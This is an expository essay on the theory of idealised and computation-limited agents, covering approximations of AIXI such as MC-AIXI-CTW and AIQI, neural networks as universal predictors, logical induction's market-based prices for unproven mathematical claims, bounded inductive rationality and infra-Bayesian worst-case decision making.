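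The number of possible trees grows doubly exponentially with the maximum depth. Context-tree weighting can still compute the exact weighted average of their predictions, with work per bit that grows only in proportion to the depth, because each new bit affects only the contexts that match the recent history. Smaller trees get more weight, as shorter programs do in AIXI.

To plan, the agent uses Monte Carlo tree search instead of calculating over every possible future. It simulates a limited number of futures, drawing percepts from its learned model. In each simulation, it favours actions that did well in earlier ones, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried, and then finishes with random actions. It then takes the action with the highest average reward. With unlimited simulations, these averages would converge on the values from the full calculation.

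MC-AIXI-CTW planned only 2 to 12 steps ahead, which is often too few for new information to increase its reward. Veness and colleagues therefore made it take some random actions while learning. They then turned off the random actions and measured its average reward over 5,000 steps.

| Game | Task | Steps of experience | Search time per step | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1D maze | Find the goal among four cells that look alike | 5,000 | 0.1 s | 0.50 |
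| Cheese maze | Find cheese while sensing only adjacent walls | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 |
| Tiger | Listen for a tiger behind one of two doors, then open the other | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 |
| Extended tiger | The same, but listen while seated and stand up before opening a door | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 |
| 4×4 grid | Reach one corner without seeing anything | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | Beat an opponent that moves at random | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 |
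| Biased rock-paper-scissors | Exploit an opponent that repeats rock after winning with it | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | Play three-card poker against an equilibrium strategy | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 |

The games use different reward scales, so scores can't be compared across games. In Kuhn poker, for example, the best possible average is 1/18, or about 0.06. Veness and colleagues report optimal or nearly optimal play in all eight games. A simpler planner that didn't build a search tree did almost as well in most of them, but its score in extended tiger was −0.97. They concluded that in most of these games, learning an accurate model mattered more than planning many steps ahead.

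They also tried a version of Pac-Man in which the agent could sense only nearby walls, food it could smell or see, and ghosts in its line of sight. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

The agent's hypotheses exclude any pattern that depends on more than a fixed number of recent bits. Suppose a sequence has a 1 after every 200 zeros. When the last 96 bits are all 0, a tree of depth 96 cannot distinguish a point where the next 1 is due immediately from one where it is due in a hundred steps. Such a tree also can't represent Putnam's rule about prime-numbered positions, because that requires counting. Other patterns can be represented, but only by a tree so large that the agent would never see enough examples to learn them. For this reason, Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect their agent to handle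 real images or sound.

### Predicting returns instead of the world

Planning takes up much of MC-AIXI-CTW's computing time. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduces AIQI, an agent that doesn't plan. AIQI predicts the return, or total discounted reward, that will follow each possible action, without modeling the observations along the way. It then takes the action with the highest predicted return, except for a small proportion of random actions.

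The return from an action is known only after H steps. AIQI therefore adds returns to its history at intervals of at least H steps, so that each one is complete before the next prediction. It keeps a separate predictor for each possible starting point in the interval, so one of them can always make a forecast.

The returns depend on how AIQI itself will act later, so its guarantee requires a grain of truth, which Kim and Lee get from reflective oracles. With a grain of truth, AIQI's actions eventually come within ε of optimal in every environment in its class. An agent that never randomises, such as AIXI, can't achieve this in every computable environment when ε is below ¼. But AIQI can misjudge actions when it learns from another agent's history. If that agent usually followed a good opening move with bad ones, AIQI would learn to avoid the opening.

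Kim and Lee also built a computable version that predicts returns with context-tree weighting. They compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW in biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 grid, with eight runs of each. Their agent did better for the same computing time in all three games. However, they ran it for 100,000 steps and MC-AIXI-CTW for only 10,000, and they cut MC-AIXI-CTW's simulations to 200 per step, or 40 in the grid. They note that MC-AIXI-CTW can still reach optimal play with far more computation. The experiments show that predicting returns directly can save computing time, but both agents use context trees and so miss the same kinds of patterns.

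### Neural networks as universal predictors

A neural network can replace the context tree. Suppose someone trains a network on many sequences of coin tosses, half from a coin that gives heads with probability ¾ and half from one that gives heads with probability ¼. The sequences aren't labelled by coin, and training adjusts the network to reduce its average loss in bits. After one head, the first coin is three times as likely as the second, so the Bayesian probability of another head is ¾ × ¾ + ¼ × ¼, or 0.625. This forecast also has the lowest average loss. Training therefore pushes the network towards Bayesian forecasts, although nobody has programmed it to keep track of hypotheses.

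If the sequences come from random programs instead of two coins, the ideal forecasts are those of a Solomonoff-style mixture. Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on such data in 2024. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as showing that such training could in principle reach the universal limit. The paper extends the idea to pretraining, in which a large language model learns to predict text from across the internet. It describes pretraining as a resource-bounded approximation of universal compression that improves with scale. Compression and prediction are equivalent here because a good forecaster can encode a sequence in few bits.

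This argument identifies the best possible forecasts for a given set of training data, but it doesn't show how close a network gets to them. That depends on whether the network is large enough to represent those forecasts and whether training finds them. Internet text is not the output of random programs, so the ideal forecasts for it come from a mixture over whatever processes produced the text. A trained network is also a computable predictor, so there is some computable sequence it fails to predict. Legg's theorem doesn't rule out broad abilities, because a network with billions of learned weights can be very complex even if its training algorithm is short.

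### An upper bound or a different problem?

Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter and Legg, treat AIXI as an upper bound on intelligence, using a measure that Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. The measure averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones, and AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. They think AIXI also suggests a way to turn a pretrained predictor into a general agent, by adding explicit planning and decision-making. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't directly provide a recipe for building an engine.

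Genewein and colleagues grant that this theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. They accept that a specialised system may beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, and that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure of usefulness in ours. They describe their arguments that current methods could lead to superintelligence as "neither complete nor conclusive".

The results of the two approaches support the first concession. The agents derived most directly from AIXI have mastered small games. Among the achievements of today's leading AI models, Genewein and colleagues list translating 500,000 lines of code into another programming language in under two weeks.

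Demski and Garrabrant had argued years earlier that embedded agents face problems different in kind from the problem of approximating a Bayesian. Approximation means taking the ideal as given and trying to get close to it with less computation. But an agent inside the world also has to decide which calculations are worth doing, and to act on beliefs whose consequences it has not worked out.

The approximations support this to some extent. AIXItl's designers set l and t in advance, and Veness and colleagues chose the depth of the trees and the number of simulations. These agents don't consider whether further computation is worthwhile, and they exchange actions and percepts with the world through fixed channels. Modern language models can use more or less computation on a problem before they answer, and may learn to do this well. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far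 such models learn to make the kind of decisions that AIXI makes through explicit planning.

The evidence shows that people can build very capable systems without a close approximation of AIXI or a finished theory of embedded agency, but it leaves open which theory would best explain those systems. Their success fits the view that they approximate universal prediction, but it is a weak test of that view, because nobody can compute how far a network's forecasts are from M's. Their success also doesn't refute Demski and Garrabrant, since a system can handle limited computation well in practice without anyone having a theory of how it should.

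## What would a theory of reasoning with limited computation look like?

An agent with a reflective oracle still has unlimited computing power, so it is logically omniscient, meaning it knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Real reasoners are often unsure what follows from their beliefs. This is called logical uncertainty, and ordinary probability theory cannot represent it.

Before anyone computes a certain very distant decimal digit of π, a sensible probability that it is a 7 is about 10%. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) explains why a Bayesian cannot give that answer. The definition of π determines the digit, so either the claim that it is a 7 or the negation of that claim is a theorem. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Every statement implies a theorem, so if the digit is a 7, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that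 it is. The Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning makes the probability 0.

The statistician I. J. Good recognised this problem in 1950. In 1967, the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed that B must be at least as probable as A only after someone has proved that A implies B. This removes the contradiction but doesn't determine what the probabilities should be before the proof.

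### Why updating on theorems fails

*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves that no computable probability distribution respects all of logic for Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Such a distribution would have to give every theorem a probability of 1. Whenever the axioms prove two claims incompatible, the probability that one or the other is true would also have to equal the sum of their probabilities.

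If a program could compute such a distribution, a second program could use it to go through the sentences of arithmetic in order, accepting either each sentence or its negation. It would always choose one that has positive probability together with everything accepted so far. At least one of the two always does, and the program can confirm this with a precise enough estimate. The accepted sentences would be consistent, include every theorem and settle every question in arithmetic. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that no program can produce such a list.

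Limit computable distributions of this kind exist. Leike and Hutter treated limit computability as the minimum requirement for a useful ideal, but Mercier and colleagues consider it far too weak. Many statistical methods also have only long-run guarantees, but statisticians usually know how fast they converge. Nobody knows how fast the approximations to these distributions converge, and for finite beings, falling just short of computability is no better than falling far short.

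The other obvious approach is to start with a computable distribution that ignores some logical constraints, then update it on each theorem as it is proved. Bayesian updating converges if the prior gives the truth positive probability, but here the prior gives it zero. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the joint probability M gives to the first n axioms of Peano arithmetic falls to zero as n grows. Because M dominates every computable distribution, the probability that any of them gives to these axioms also falls to zero.

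Without that minimum weight, a claim's probability can swing back and forth forever. Suppose a claim and its negation each start with a weight of ½. The first theorem cuts the claim's weight to 0.05, so its probability falls to about 9%. The second cuts the negation's weight to 0.005, so the claim's probability rises to about 91%. The third cuts the claim's weight to 0.0005, so its probability falls back to about 9%. If the truth had a weight of 0.01, the total weight could never fall below 0.01, and the swings would have to stop.

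### Probabilities as prices

Mercier and colleagues end by asking for something between a distribution that assigns probability 1 to every theorem and one that does not reflect logical relations at all. Logical induction, published ten years earlier, is one answer. It allows beliefs to be inconsistent at any finite time, but requires that no efficient betting strategy can exploit them without limit.

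Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had used a similar idea to defend the laws of probability. They showed that someone whose probabilities break those laws will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who knows a theorem the other person doesn't can also construct a Dutch book, so avoiding every Dutch book requires logical omniscience. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this requirement by limiting the bookmaker's computing time.

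In their model, a share in a sentence φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner's probability for φ on day n, Pₙ(φ), is the price at which anyone may buy or sell the share that day. A slow process publishes theorems, and by day n it might, for example, have published every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares to buy or sell. If it buys Tᵢ(φ) shares of φ on day i, with negative numbers for sales, its net worth after day n is

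Σ (i ≤ n) Σ (φ) Tᵢ(φ) · (W(φ) − Pᵢ(φ))

Here W is a "world", an assignment of true (1) or false (0) to each sentence. A world is plausible on day n if it obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with every theorem published by then. A trader exploits the prices if its net worth, over all days and all worlds plausible on each day, is bounded below but not above. A trader is efficient if it chooses its strategy for day n in time at most polynomial in n. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

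Suppose a share of "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents, and a proof of the sentence appears on day 100. A trader who buys one share a day has at most $50 at risk by then. From that day, its 100 shares are worth $100 in every plausible world, and each further share it buys earns 50 cents.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle, without knowing what they mean. Suppose "φ or ψ" is a theorem but neither φ nor ψ can be proved. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5. Once "φ or ψ" is proved, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

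A trader's orders must also change continuously as prices change. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any other, it would trade at every price. If its orders change continuously, they must pass through zero between buying and selling, so at some price it does neither.

### How the algorithm sets the prices

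The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues give combines all efficient traders into one firm, then sets prices that prevent the firm from profiting.

The construction first lists every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit, so every efficient trader appears in the list. A program that fails to produce a valid order within its limit makes no trade that day. The kth trader on the list joins the firm on day k.

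The algorithm then makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down any trade that could make a copy lose more than its budget in some plausible world. The copy of trader k with budget b gets a weight of 2^(−k−b) in the firm. The firm can lose at most $2, the sum of b · 2^(−k−b) over all k and b.

Suppose a rule raises the price of each sentence the firm wants to buy and lowers the price of each one it wants to sell, keeping every price between 0 and 1. Because the orders are continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices stays unchanged under this rule. At those prices, the firm buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't make a profit in any world. The algorithm sets the prices for day n by searching lists of fractions for prices close enough to these that the firm gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars that day. The firm's total gains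 therefore stay below $1.

If some efficient trader exploited these prices, one of its budgeted copies would have unlimited gains. The firm would receive a fixed fraction of those gains and could lose at most $2 on everything else, so its gains would also be unlimited. This contradicts the $1 limit, so no efficient trader exploits the prices.

### The digits of π

Suppose that on day n the market prices the claim that a certain digit of π is a 7, and that the digit's position grows so fast with n that nobody can compute the digit by day n. Suppose also that no efficient method can pick out some of these digits as more likely than others to be 7s. Mathematicians haven't proved this about π, but it seems to be true.

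If the price were 5 cents on infinitely many of these days, a trader could buy whenever it was that low, waiting for earlier claims to settle before risking more. A thousand shares would cost $50 and pay about $100, since about a tenth of the claims are true. The trader's profits would grow without limit while its possible losses stayed bounded. If the price were often 15 cents, another trader could profit by selling. The price on the day must therefore approach 10 cents, although nobody has programmed that number into the algorithm. When the theorem prover eventually works out a digit, the price of that claim moves to 0 or 1.

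If an efficient method could predict some of the digits, a trader could use it to profit from a price of 10 cents, so the prices would have to reflect the method's predictions.

### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues prove their other theorems in much the same way, by describing a trader that would exploit any prices lacking the property they want to prove.

| Property | Trader that would profit if it failed |
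|---|---|
| The price of each sentence converges | Buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 each time the price swings |
| The prices of theorems converge to 1 | Buys a theorem at 90 cents every day after its proof appears |
| If two sentences are incompatible, their limiting prices add up to that of "one or the other" | Buys whichever side is cheaper and sells the other |
| A sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute has a limiting price strictly between 0 and 1 | As the price falls towards 0, spends 50 cents on one share, 25 cents on the next, and so on |

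Together, these results imply that the limiting prices form a consistent probability distribution. This is compatible with the impossibility proof for computable distributions, because the limit is not computable and the prices on any particular day may be inconsistent.

Convergence alone is easy, because a program could price every sentence at 0 and change the price to 1 when a proof appears. The more impressive result is that a logical inductor learns patterns before the proofs arrive. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms can't prove this in general. For each input n, running the program proves that its output is one of the three, though this may take far longer than n days. If a fast program can write down a sequence of theorems like these, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1. The prices of the three separate claims, that the output is 0, that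 it is 1 and that it is 2, also come to add up to about 1 long before anyone knows which is true.

If a fast program can list programs that all halt, the inductor also learns to expect them to halt. If the listed programs never halt, it learns not to expect them to halt within any computable number of steps, even if the axioms can't prove that they run forever. This doesn't solve the halting problem, because it guarantees nothing about any single program.

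The calibration theorem applies to claims that a logical inductor gives a particular probability, such as about 80%, on the day assigned to each claim. If the proportion of these claims that are true converges, it converges to about 80%. The condition is necessary because claims can come in ever larger groups that are all true or all false. Even good forecasts of 50% for each claim could then look badly calibrated for a billion days at a time.

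A logical inductor also learns what its own prices are. If the nth sentence in a sequence is true exactly when its price on day n is below 80 cents, the prices approach 80 cents so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side they will fall on. A reflective oracle avoids a similar contradiction by answering at random, but a logical inductor avoids it with an ordinary computation. This depends on the continuity rule, because a trader who could react to arbitrarily small price differences could still profit.

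### The relation to Solomonoff induction

Logical inductors can also predict observations. One adds symbols b₁, b₂, b₃, … to the language, each standing for an observed bit that the axioms do not constrain. The probability of a string of n bits is then the probability that the inductor assigns, in the limit, to the sentence specifying those bits. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these probabilities dominate M, so M's loss bound also holds for them up to a constant.

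M does not dominate the limiting prices in return, because they give positive probability to all the axioms of Peano arithmetic being true together, and M gives this a probability of zero. In this respect, the limit of a computable process is better for reasoning about arithmetic than the Solomonoff prior.

But this holds only in the limit. Sterkenburg's objection to approximations of M applies here too, because any program that picks a day and reads that day's prices is a computable predictor.

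### How long is the long run?

Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend their algorithm for practical use. It searches for prices by brute force, and they describe its running time as "abysmal". They see it as doing for logical uncertainty what Solomonoff induction does for prediction.

Its theorems also give no useful limit on how long it takes to reach good beliefs. Suppose a program could take any sentence and calculate a day after which, if the sentence is a theorem, its price would always be above 99 cents, and could do the same for every threshold closer to a dollar. We could then test whether a sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking, for each threshold, whether the price was still too low after the calculated day. One of these searches would always succeed, because the price of a non-theorem converges to less than a dollar. This would decide which sentences are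 provable, which no program can do.

The logical induction criterion permits any mistake that lasts for a finite time. A logical inductor would still be one if someone set every price on day 23 to zero, or if its prices for the first billion days were nonsense. So the criterion can't show whether a robot with an hour to think has used that hour well.

Logical inductors also assign probabilities to all sentences, including ones that have no bearing on any decision. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm does not solve the problem of choosing what to think about.

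### Decisions without logical omniscience

Agents also need probabilities for unproven statements when they make decisions. FairBot is a program that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that versions of FairBot with limited computation distinguish only between finding the proof within their budget and not finding it. It presents logical induction as one way to assign probabilities to statements that have not yet been proved or disproved, but an agent also needs a rule for acting on those probabilities.

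*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a criterion for agents that face a sequence of decisions. At each step, the agent chooses an option and estimates its reward, which is between 0 and 1. Each hypothesis also recommends an option and promises a reward. The hypotheses might be all the programs that run within some time limit.

The criterion requires, first, that the agent's estimates not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent estimates, the agent may keep rejecting it only if it has tested the hypothesis by taking the actions it recommends, and the rewards have fallen short of the predictions by a total that grows without limit. Unlike AIXItl, this agent judges such predictions by experience and does not require proofs of them.

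Suppose that at each step the agent can take a known payment x or bet on a distant binary digit of π, which pays 1 if the digit is 1 and 0 otherwise. One hypothesis always recommends the payment and promises exactly x. Following it always earns x, so the agent's estimate of its reward must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable, tests of this hypothesis earn 0.5 on average, so the agent can't keep rejecting it either. Other hypotheses can promise amounts ever closer to ½, so the agent's estimate must approach at least the larger of x and ½. The agent must also earn what it estimates, so it has to learn to bet when x is below ½ and take the payment when x is above ½, whereas Bayesian decision theory would only tell it to calculate the digit.

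The criterion also handles a decision in which logical omniscience leads to a contradiction. The first option gives a reward of ½, and the second gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew the value of both options would know which one it was going to choose, and would then prefer the other. But an agent that learns from experience receives 0 whenever it takes the second option, so it learns to take the first.

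Oesterheld and colleagues prove that agents with limited computation can meet their criterion. Such an agent learns to value random lotteries at their expected reward. If some option always guarantees at least a certain reward, the agent also learns to earn at least that much on average. When two of these agents play a game repeatedly, they can converge to any pattern of play that gives each of them at least what it could secure alone. These patterns include cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but because many patterns are often possible, the theory often can't predict which one the agents will reach.

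Oesterheld and colleagues model agents that consider only the reward from the current decision, so their theory does not cover plans that give up reward now to gain more later. Its guarantees also hold only in the long run. The researchers argue that no theory could tell an agent how best to use, say, ten hours of computing on any problem it might face.

### Hypotheses about part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, addresses realizability rather than limits on computation. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. The true world only has to belong to one of these sets, and the agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected reward. If the agent knows only that a coin gives heads with a probability between ¼ and ¾, a bet that pays 1 on heads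 has a worst-case expected value of ¼, so the agent prefers a guaranteed payment of 0.3. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), one type of hypothesis recommends an action in each situation and sets a minimum for the expected reward plus the value of the next situation. It makes no predictions about the other actions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares these agents with ordinary reinforcement learning agents, which learn from rewards by trial and error, and reports that the infra-Bayesian agents are more robust in the worst case. But preparing for the worst case can lower the average reward when it doesn't occur. If the coin is fair, the agent gives up an average of 0.2 each time it refuses the bet.
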